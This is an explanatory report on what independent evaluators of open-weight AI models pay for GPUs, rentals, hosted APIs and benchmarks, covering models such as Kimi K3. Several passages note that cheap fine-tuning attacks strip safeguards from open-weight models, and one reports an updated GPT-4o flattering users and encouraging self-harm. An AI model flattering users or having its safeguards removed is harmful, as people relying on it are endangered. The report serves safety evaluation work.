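# Compute and Cost Barriers Facing Independent Evaluators of Open-Weight AI Models

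## Why models that are free to download still cost money to test

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes more than a trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot post the weights of many of their models online. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reserves "open-source" for models that also come with open code, sufficient documentation of the training data and a permissive licence. Many downloadable models don't meet all of these conditions.

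Open weights help independent evaluators, meaning people or bodies that test a model and neither built it nor answer to its developer. Once they have a copy, the developer cannot withdraw it or change it between tests. Developers of closed models retire old versions, and nobody can then repeat findings that relied on those versions. But Miller and colleagues note in a footnote that people who download a model "must have sufficient compute to run or modify it".

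Compute is processing capacity, and for AI it mostly means GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a word. A large model does billions of multiplications for each new token, so its weights have to sit in fast memory close to the processors. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has more than a trillion parameters, and its download is over 600 gigabytes. The newsletter Understanding AI mentions a Reddit user who ran a compressed version on a personal computer with a GPU attached, at half a token per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 33 minutes, and a benchmark of 1,000 such answers takes about 23 days.

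The Reddit user relied on quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 405 at 8. But a quantized model may not behave exactly like the original.

Many open-weight models are far smaller, and some run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Safety testing is still difficult because the most capable models, which could do the most harm, tend to be large. They are also close behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

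*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible. Release determines whether a component, such as the weights, is available at all. Access depends on whether people can pay for the infrastructure to run it (which the paper calls "resourcing"), have the skill or the interface to operate it, and get something that serves their purpose. So a closed model behind a cheap online service can be easier for a poor university group to examine than an open-weight model the group is free to download. Ordinary free software seldom raises this difficulty, because it usually runs on a computer its user already has. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) write in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that AI models need compute, further training, deployment and oversight for their "activation", and that few actors can supply these.

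### Three routes to a running model

An evaluator can buy GPUs, rent them, or pay someone else to run the model.

An evaluator who buys GPUs pays a large sum upfront, then pays for electricity, cooling and maintenance, but has full control of the hardware and can keep sensitive test material on site. An evaluator who rents pays by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The usual rental unit is a node, a single server in which typically eight GPUs share the work. Both options count here as self-hosting, because the evaluator downloads the weights and sets up the machine. Setup includes choosing an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text. Common engines include vLLM and SGLang.

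A hosted API is a paid service that runs the model on its own machines and returns outputs over the internet. The host may be the model's developer (a first-party host) or another company (a third-party host), and it usually charges by the token. Using an API requires far less money upfront than buying hardware. For DeepSeek v3 in early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues listed a cost of at least $256,000 for the GPUs alone, and an API price of $1.10 per million output tokens. An evaluator with a few hundred dollars can therefore query a model they couldn't afford to run themselves, but they give up control over how the host configures the model and when it changes that configuration.

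Once a model is running, the evaluator also needs a harness, the software that presents a benchmark's tasks to the model and scores the results. Testing an agent, a model that acts over many steps, also requires a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns their output to it. Each step adds tokens, so an agent test can use far more compute than a question-and-answer test with the same number of tasks.

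### Four kinds of safety test

Which route will do depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated computer network. The evaluator only needs to send inputs and read outputs, so a hosted API is enough. Safeguard tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests and how easily a carefully written prompt can get around the refusal. A hosted API is enough for these too, provided the evaluator knows whether the host has added its own filters. In other tests, evaluators modify the model and then measure it again, most often after fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on chosen examples). They need the weights and enough compute to train them, or a host that permits the particular change. Evaluators who study the model's internals examine the values it computes between input and output, so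 they need a copy that lets them record those values.

Miller and colleagues reviewed some 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found 258 that used open models in ways requiring the weights, which they compared with 137 papers that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of use they identified, only prompting needed no access to weights. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals only "predominantly" required it, because some developers of closed models offer limited versions of both. Researchers working with closed models did almost nothing but prompt them.

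The finding supports the view that open weights help research, but mainly for models that researchers can afford to run. Most of the models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which a single GPU or a small cluster can probably run. Kimi K2 Thinking has more than fourteen times as many parameters as the largest of these, and it isn't safe to assume that researchers do the same work with models of that size.

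Evaluators who pay for a hosted API instead of GPUs learn less about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, says in its guidance on open-weight systems that testing inputs and outputs is useful but does not let auditors assess the risks of a modified model.

### Why outsiders need to test these models

A developer can fix a fault in a closed model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After outside evaluation found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, because other people already had copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers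 of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix.

Users can also remove a model's built-in protections. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that the university's engineers and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tampered with 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one. A regulator can therefore learn from a safeguard test how an open-weight model refuses requests as shipped, but little about the model a determined user will have a week later.

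Few developers report running such tests themselves. Casper and colleagues found no tests under tampering in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. They knew of only one model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful ends before release to see what it could then do. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also reports adversarial fine-tuning of the company's Inkling models, along with tests by three outside organisations.

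The broadest count comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices were designed largely for closed models and miss risk factors specific to open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" (PE) approaches to fill the gap, and reviews how 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026 were evaluated. One family met all four criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most (at least 19) met none. Low scores were to be expected because the paper had just proposed the standard it applied, though hardly scores this low. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this review and the paper on open technical problems, so the two are not fully independent sources.

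A voluntary federal safety review for AI models in the United States apparently leaves out open-weight models, Tech Policy Press reported in August 2026, so official review does not fill the gap in testing.

Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack that strips a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker needs only one such attack to work, but an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do has to pay for many, including those that fail. Each attempt can vary the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and Casper and colleagues call an exhaustive search computationally prohibitive.

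### The evaluators and their means

Outsiders already do much of the testing on at least some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2026) compared 186 reports that developers issued at model release with 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and with more rigour. The study included both open and closed models and left out subjects such as biosecurity. Tests of bias and harmful content mostly need only prompts, so the result does not show that outsiders do equally well on tests that require GPUs.

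Government institutes have the widest range of equipment. UK AISI runs narrow cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty and "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack unaided. In July 2026 it published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had picked as likely leaders in this field. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In NIST's announcement, the Secretary of Commerce took the result as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Although CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, it answers to a government with an interest in the outcome.

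Nonprofits work on a smaller range of questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in advanced models, reviewed the method OpenAI had used in its own fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss (METR, 2025). It worked from material that OpenAI shared and did not attempt an overall assessment of the model. Such a review needs little compute and can catch errors in a developer's reasoning, but it leaves the developer in charge of the experiments.

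The number of models that university groups test varies widely. The Waterloo project covered 21. *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name* (2026) tests how well models compare images, not how safe they are. It covers five open-weight models of 9 to 38 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Even so, the researchers limited all tests of the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, to a subset of 1,000 image pairs "due to computational constraints".

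The evaluators with the fewest resources are volunteers, such as the Reddit user who got half a token per second, and small teams that fit evaluation around other work. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* reports what one such team spent on AI4Math, its set of 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish. Besides salaries, the team spent about $1,750 on prizes for people who contributed problems and $290 on compute, mostly API credits. It estimates that about three full-time staff could repeat the work in three to four months. Labour was the main expense, and compute was cheap only because the team sent prompts to hosted models. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model would have cost far more than $290.

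### Scale, rigour and independence

This report compares what these evaluators get for their money on three measures: scale, rigour and independence. Scale is the number of models and tasks tested, the number of attempts at each task, and the amount of text a model may produce per attempt. Rigour is how well the results support the conclusion. It is weaker if the evaluator did not run the model as its developer specified, if the evaluator made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or if a difference between two scores could be due to chance. Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose the test and publish the results without the consent of anyone who has a stake in them. A company that donates compute may have such a stake.

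AI4Math was rigorous and independent but small. It used its own questions, kept the prompts and scoring constant, and repeated the test to measure how much results varied by chance. Rankings from a single run were unstable, and averaging two runs removed most of the instability. However, more runs cannot make up for a shortage of questions. For a model that gets half of 105 problems right, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is nearly five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish many pairs of models.

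## The GPUs a large open model needs and what they cost to rent

The AI4Math team needed no GPUs of its own. An evaluator who self-hosts does, and how many depends mostly on memory.

### How much memory a model takes

A running model takes up memory for its weights and for the text it is processing:

*memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory*

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 140 gigabytes (GB) of weights. The H100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU that is still common on the rental market, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two of them. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights shrink to 35 GB and fit on one. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b at roughly 4 bits per parameter, or about 60 GB, so it also runs on a single H100.

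Bigger models need a whole node of eight GPUs. Eight H100s (640 GB in total) can hold Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits per parameter but not at 16. Kimi K2 Thinking, at a little over 600 GB, would fit on the same node but leave less than 5 GB per GPU for everything besides the weights. Eight H200s, which have 141 GB each, can hold any of these with room to spare.

"Everything else" is mostly the key-value cache. A model computes a set of values for each token it reads or writes, and uses them to produce later tokens. The inference engine keeps these values in memory so that the GPUs don't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of texts being processed at once, so an evaluator who sends fifty questions in parallel needs enough memory for all fifty. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than inference.

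Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take 1,400 GB. The download is 1,561 GB, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the GPU rental company Hyperstack's account of running the model the day after its release. It is larger because the 4-bit format adds a shared scale factor for each block of weights and Moonshot left some parts of the model at 16 bits. At 16 bits throughout, the weights would take 5,600 GB.

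Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 896 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. Including the parts that every token passes through, the model uses 104 billion parameters per token, under 4% of the total. It therefore does about as much calculation per token as a 104-billion-parameter model.

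The model still needs enough memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters. The router chooses experts separately for each token, and nobody knows in advance which ones the next token will need. The engine could leave idle experts in ordinary computer memory or on disk and copy them to the GPU when the router picks them. This is how a personal computer can run such a model at all, at speeds like the half token per second of the Reddit user in the previous section. But copying takes so much longer than calculating that the GPU spends nearly all its time waiting, so a benchmark of any size requires every expert to be in GPU memory.

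### Fitting Kimi K3 onto real hardware

Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB of memory, so a node of eight has 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little for the weights alone. The newer B300 has 288 GB, so a node of eight has 2,304 GB and leaves about 740 GB for the cache and other overheads. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* gives eight B300s or sixteen B200s as the minimum, and says the model "can barely fit" on the single B300 node. vLLM also supports a node of eight AMD MI355X GPUs.

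Evaluators with older GPUs need more of them. Hyperstack used 32 H100s in four nodes. A user who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's page for the model used 16 H200s in two nodes.

The H100 cluster needs 32 GPUs, more than the memory formula implies. Twenty H100s have 1,600 GB, slightly more than the weights take up, and 24 would leave some room for the cache. But the engine splits every layer evenly across the GPUs, so the number of GPUs must divide both the 96 "heads" (parallel units of calculation) in each of Kimi K3's attention layers and the model's internal width of 7,168. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 divide both, and 16 H100s can't hold the weights. Large GPUs also usually rent by the node, so an evaluator who needs slightly more than one node pays for two.

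Even 32 H100s leave less memory free than their total capacity suggests. An even split of the weights would put 45.4 GB on each GPU (in binary gigabytes, which the software uses), but Hyperstack's logs show 59.6 GB. The cache and related stores took another 7 GB, leaving about 10 GB free. Hyperstack reports that the server ran with the model's full context window, the longest text it accepts, which is about a million tokens. But a single text of that length would not have fitted, because the logs show that the cache could hold only 140,352 tokens, shared among all requests. That works out to about 28 kilobytes per token on every GPU, so a million-token text would need about 29 GB per GPU, far more than was free.

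Few safety tests use a million tokens of text, but many produce long answers. If each answer runs to 30,000 tokens, Hyperstack's cache holds four at a time. The sixteen H200s had a 308,608-token cache, which holds ten. An evaluator could fit more by cutting answers short, but the test would be less rigorous. The vLLM developers warn that Kimi K3 writes a lot before it answers, and that a low score more often comes from a truncated answer than a wrong one.

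### Who rents GPUs, and for how long

Two main kinds of company rent out GPUs: big general cloud providers such as Amazon, known as hyperscalers, and younger firms that specialise in GPUs, known as neoclouds. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how they divide up their stock. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. It also sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in the market.

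Most capacity goes to customers who sign long contracts. AI labs sign "offtakes" of four or five years for 50 megawatts of computing or more, which SemiAnalysis equates to at least 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, a version of the B300 for rack-sized systems. Neoclouds like these deals because lenders will accept a five-year contract with a large customer as security for a loan to build the data centre. Smaller labs and AI companies mostly sign contracts of one to three years. Large buyers who have run short of computing also sign one-year contracts, and SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the best indicator of how tight supply is.

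Short-term customers get what remains. On-demand rental lets a customer take a node at a posted hourly price and give it back at any time. Spot rental is usually cheaper, but the provider can reclaim the machine when someone else wants it. SemiAnalysis says short-term rental is in many cases "residual capacity", though firms such as Runpod and Lambda make a business of it.

Independent evaluators mostly have to rent GPUs short-term. Developers often release models with little notice. An evaluator then needs a large node for a few hours to a few weeks, and may not need one that size again until the next release. At the $2.35 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis gives for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026, a year of Hyperstack's 32-GPU cluster would cost about $659,000, whether or not the evaluator used it. Only an institute with a steady queue of models or an evaluator with donated GPU time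 could justify that.

Short commitments also cost more per hour, at least for the newest hardware. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay per megawatt of data-centre capacity under contracts of different lengths. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million per megawatt a year, and five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At SemiAnalysis' figure of about 480 GPUs per megawatt, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the long ones $2.30 to $4.45. The conversion is rough because the contracts differ in date, hardware and the definition of a megawatt. Still, a lab that committed early may well be paying less than half as much per GPU as an outsider who rents for a week to test the lab's model.

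On-demand GPUs can also sell out, because providers seldom change their on-demand prices, even when demand rises. SemiAnalysis reports that by March 2026 on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and some of the largest neoclouds no longer sold single nodes. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, which is normally cheaper than on-demand. An evaluator with money but no contract could have waited months for GPUs and missed the period when a new model spreads.

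### Prices from October 2025 to December 2026

According to SemiAnalysis, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many observers had expected prices to fall as newer GPUs arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from coding agents, image and video generation, and the growing use of open-weight models, and to a memory shortage that made new servers more expensive and delayed some data centres.

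H100 prices look very different in another series from the same firm. The price table accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the H100 composite at $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, a slight fall during a severe shortage. The composite is a weighted average of rental prices from many providers, with hyperscalers counting for more. It rejects sudden jumps, and when a provider's price is missing, it temporarily reuses the last one. These rules keep the index stable but make it a poor indicator of sudden shortages. The table's on-demand column shows the shortage more clearly, listing $2.20 to $3.00 until January and "Sold Out" from February.

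Indexes also differ in whether they track advertised prices or prices paid. In mid-October 2026, completed neocloud rentals of H100s averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The average for completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, and large customers negotiate, so an evaluator renting one node for a weekend will probably pay closer to the advertised price.

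The financial data company S&P Global began publishing a more standardised set of prices on 1 December 2026. Its Platts division now assesses separate on-demand and interruptible (spot) rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 every day, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). These separate prices should suit evaluators better than a one-year index, if enough of the market adopts them.

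Price data for the newer GPUs are less complete, but their prices clearly rose more steeply. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the B200 was $3.68 in April 2026. By late November, the B200 cost $9.07 on an index of completed rentals from the price-data firm Ornn. The two series use different methods, but these are very unlikely to account for a 2.5-fold difference. The H100 stayed below $3 over roughly the same period.

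Prices then eased in November, though not for every GPU. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Cailian Press report, gives Ornn's figures. The B300's price had fallen 24% from its mid-October peak to $10.87, which implies a peak of about $14.30. The H200 had fallen 16% from its 11 November peak to $6.53, and the B200 had fallen 8.8% from its 8 November peak to $9.07.

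Sellers' behaviour fits these figures. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of B200-generation GPUs from about $15 to between $10 and $12 an hour, according to a SemiAnalysis client report summarised in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Small customers were then paying roughly the same rate as Anthropic and Google, which rent in bulk. Anthropic also decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggest that some AI startups had committed to more capacity than they could use.

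The fall in prices may not last. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a second set of prices, for 28 November. It puts the B300, the GPU that matters most for running Kimi K3, at $10.85, almost exactly Ornn's figure. But it reports that the H200 rose 14.7% in a week to $6.88, the B200 rose to $9.52 and the H100 rose slightly to $2.95. EconoTimes doesn't name the index it used, so its figures deserve less trust than Ornn's.

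EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's statement that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. As a seller, he has a reason to talk prices up, so his claim about small deployments is the more believable of the two. But the small customers he has in mind use thousands of GPUs. An evaluator who wants eight may have to wait for the lower prices to reach companies that rent single nodes.

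### A day and a week of Kimi K3

The table below prices the four Nvidia set-ups, using Ornn's late-November figures and, for the H100, EconoTimes'. It covers GPU rental alone.

| GPU | Number needed | Price per GPU-hour | Cluster per hour | Per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 8 | $10.87 | $87 | $2,087 | $14,609 |
| H100 | 32 | $2.95 | $94 | $2,266 | $15,859 |
| H200 | 16 | $6.53 | $104 | $2,508 | $17,553 |
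| B200 | 16 | $9.07 | $145 | $3,483 | $24,380 |

The B300 has the highest price per GPU but makes the cheapest cluster, because one node is enough. AI4Math's whole compute budget of $290 would pay for three hours and twenty minutes on that node. At the October peak, the same node would have cost about $114 an hour, or $19,200 a week. An evaluator who could wait six weeks saved nearly a quarter, though few can choose when to rent.

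The H100 cluster costs only a little more but is much slower. H100s and H200s lack the circuits for multiplying 4-bit weights directly, so the software must convert the weights during each multiplication. Hyperstack's cluster also connected its four nodes by ordinary Ethernet. Because every GPU takes part in every layer, the GPUs constantly waited for data from one another. The attraction of older GPUs is the spot market, where Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for all 32 in July, or $10,752 a week, but could have lost them at any time.

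### When paying by the token is cheaper

For a test that needs only prompts and answers, the alternative is a hosted API. The rental breaks even when the tokens it generates would have cost the same from a host:

*break-even output (million tokens per hour) = cluster cost per hour ÷ API price per million tokens*

API prices vary by model and host, so the table uses three examples. The lowest, $1.10, is the price Solaiman and colleagues listed for DeepSeek v3 in early 2025. The middle price, about $5, is the average SemiAnalysis reported paying for its own use of AI tools in early 2026. The highest, $15, represents an expensive model. The cluster is the B300 node at $87 an hour.

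| API price per million tokens | Break-even per hour | Tokens per second, always busy | Tokens per second, busy 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 79 million | 22,000 | 36,600 |
| $5 | 17.4 million | 4,800 | 8,100 |
| $15 | 5.8 million | 1,600 | 2,700 |

On eight GB300s, vLLM measured a high speed of 111 tokens per second for a single user. At the B300's rental price, a million tokens would cost $218 at that speed. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass, raised the speed to 331 tokens per second, which would reduce the cost to $73.

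Running many requests at once lowers the cost further. Loading weights from memory takes much of the time, and a GPU can use the weights it has loaded for several requests before loading more. The sixteen H200s on Moonshot AI's page produced 17 tokens per second for one request and a total of 147 for 54 simultaneous requests, which lowers the cost per million tokens from about $1,730 to about $198. Total speed was still rising at 54 requests, the highest number tested. If a B300 node gained by the same factor, it would produce about 970 tokens per second at around $25 per million, still well above all three API prices in the table.

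That estimate may be pessimistic, because the H200s also had to communicate between nodes. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per GPU in its fastest configurations, on rack-sized GB300 systems. Eight B300s at that rate would produce a million tokens for about $1.50. Commercial hosts can approach such speeds because thousands of customers keep their machines busy. A single node has far less cache to spare, and an evaluator seldom has thousands of questions ready at once. The difference between $1.50 and $218, on much the same hardware, is due almost entirely to how many requests run together and how the operator arranges the GPUs.

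The comparison is simplest for short questions with long answers. An agent processes its instructions and earlier steps again each time it acts, and hosts charge for these input tokens too, usually at a lower rate than for output. An evaluator running an agent test should divide the whole expected API bill by the hours of rental it would replace. The input charges may make renting cheaper, especially if the engine can cache the repeated text.

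Idle time raises the break-even speed. If the node generates text for only a fraction *u* of the hours the evaluator pays for, the speed it needs during those hours rises by a factor of 1/*u*. The last column of the table shows the effect for a node that is busy 60% of the time. The GPUs are idle while an agent waits for a command to finish, while the evaluator fixes a bug in the harness, and after a run crashes overnight. They are also nearly idle at the end of a run, when only one or two very long answers remain. On the H200 cluster, a single remaining request would have cut output to about a ninth of its peak, at the same price per hour.

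Evaluators also pay for the time it takes to set up a model. Hyperstack's download took about 32 minutes, and the model started 11 minutes later. On a B300 node, the same 43 minutes would cost about $62, which is less than half a percent of the price of a week's rental but more than a third of the price of a two-hour one. An evaluator who compares several large models pays for set-up with each model, and one who rents on the spot market may pay again after every interruption.

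Those timings come from a working set-up. The H200 user first tried vLLM, but it used about 130 GB of memory on each GPU instead of the expected 98 GB, and doubling the number of GPUs barely reduced that. The user then switched to the SGLang engine and had to fix two more faults, one in the network settings and one in where the GPUs stored temporary files. At November prices, eight hours of troubleshooting on sixteen H200s would cost about $836 and produce no results. Such faults are most common in the first days after a release, when a safety test would be most useful. API hosts face the same faults, but an evaluator using an API pays nothing until the model answers.

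## What one evaluation costs

The price of a GPU-hour or a million tokens is only one factor in an evaluator's bill. The others depend on the test:

*cost = tasks × attempts per task × (tokens per attempt × price per token + grading per attempt + GPU-hours per attempt × price per GPU-hour)*

Hosts charge different rates for input and output tokens, so the price per token here is an average of the two. An evaluator who self-hosts pays rent on the node instead of a price per token. Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer but can cost a lot when another model or a person has to read it. The GPU-hours in the last term are for the task itself, not for running the model under test. Most tests don't need any, but some require an agent to train a small model.

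OpenAI's MLE-Bench is a test of that kind. It asks an agent to enter 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours on one GPU for each. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, worked out its cost for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. They price the GPU, a small Nvidia A10, at $1.50 an hour. With o1-preview, a closed OpenAI model, one attempt at every competition used 142.5 million tokens, or 1.9 million per competition. Their total of about $5,500 implies an average token price of roughly $19.65 per million. It leaves out grading, so the sum is:

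*75 × 1 × (1.9 million tokens × $19.65 per million + 24 hours × $1.50) = 75 × ($37.33 + $36.00) ≈ $5,500*

The GPU accounts for nearly half of this cost. Every factor outside the brackets multiplies the whole amount, so three attempts by each of six such models would cost about $99,000.

### Question-and-answer, agent and training benchmarks

The table shows the cost of running one model or agent once on each of eight benchmarks. The figures come from Ghosh and colleagues, who converted GPU time to dollars at $2.50 per H100-hour.

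| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost | Models behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 in API fees, or 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours | API fees: closed; GPU-hours: open |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 | Both |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Rerunning the code of 45 papers | $2 to $510 | Both |
| GAIA | Questions that need web research and tools | $7.80 to $2,829 | Both |
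| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks | $140 to $840 | None: GPU rental only |
| The Well | Training one new model design 80 times | about $2,400 | None: the evaluator trains the model |
| MLE-Bench | 75 Kaggle competitions | about $5,500 | Closed (o1-preview) |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 papers from scratch | about $9,500 | Closed (o1) |

HELM, from Stanford University, is the only question-and-answer benchmark in the table. Even plain questions can be expensive to run in large numbers. IBM Research estimates that evaluating a model of only 13 billion parameters on HELM can take as many as 1,000 GPU-hours. The full study of 30 models cost roughly $100,000.

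The best public accounts of what agent benchmarks cost to run come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens per attempt. Only two of the nine models, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, were open-weight, so the total mostly reflects the prices of closed models.

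Costs varied widely between benchmarks. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest of the nine, cost $13 on average, and one on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, cost over $450. The team never ran the closed model Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected a bill of about $20,000. Anthropic's default spending limit, $5,000 a month without special approval, would also have been an obstacle.

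Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800, and the cost of 242 runs at about $46,000. The figures come from HAL's own cost records, and Ndzomga is also an author of the HAL paper, so this is not an independent reproduction of HAL's total, although Ghosh and colleagues call it one.

PaperBench and RE-Bench give the agent GPUs to work with. In PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark, the agent has to replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. With the closed model o1, the API fees came to about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. The GPUs add $360. Scoring takes unusually long because the 20 papers have 8,316 separate criteria between them. A small closed model, o3-mini, can grade the replications for $66 per paper, or $1,320 in all. Using o1 as the grader would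 cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, about twice the cost of running the agent. OpenAI also made a version that costs about $4,200. It never executes the agent's code, so it may give credit for code that looks right but doesn't work.

METR's RE-Bench tests whether agents can do AI research engineering, an ability that could speed up AI development. Each of its seven tasks gives the agent up to eight hours on one to six H100s, so a full pass takes between 56 and 336 GPU-hours, with the upper figure assuming six GPUs for every task. At the late-November H100 price of $2.95 an hour, that costs $165 to $991. The agent's tokens cost extra, and only that cost depends on whether the model is open or closed.

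The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, is an extreme case, though it does not involve language models or safety. To test a new model design, a researcher trains it for 12 hours on each dataset at each of five learning rates, for a total of 960 H100-hours. A safety evaluator who has to fine-tune a model many times faces a similar problem, because the number of training runs sets the minimum compute needed.

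### What open-weight models cost to test

HAL's detailed results include several open-weight models. On CORE-Bench Hard, with the same scaffold for each model, gpt-oss-120b cost $4.21 to run and reproduced 11% of the papers. DeepSeek V3.1 cost $12.55 and reproduced 20%, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $412 and reproduced 51%.

Open-weight models can still be expensive to evaluate, though. On the same benchmark, the January 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 cost $81, more than six times as much as V3.1, and reproduced only 7% of the papers. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, DeepSeek V3 cost $12.66 and scored 2%, while OpenAI's closed o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, cost $9.22 and scored 28%. A low price per token saves little if an agent takes many steps without finishing the task.

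UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the most useful comparison for safety testing, with costs for one of the institute's cyber ranges. The range has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI reports average progress over ten runs.

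| Model | One run of 100 million tokens | Ten runs | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | about $850 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $460 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $11.90 | $0.012 |

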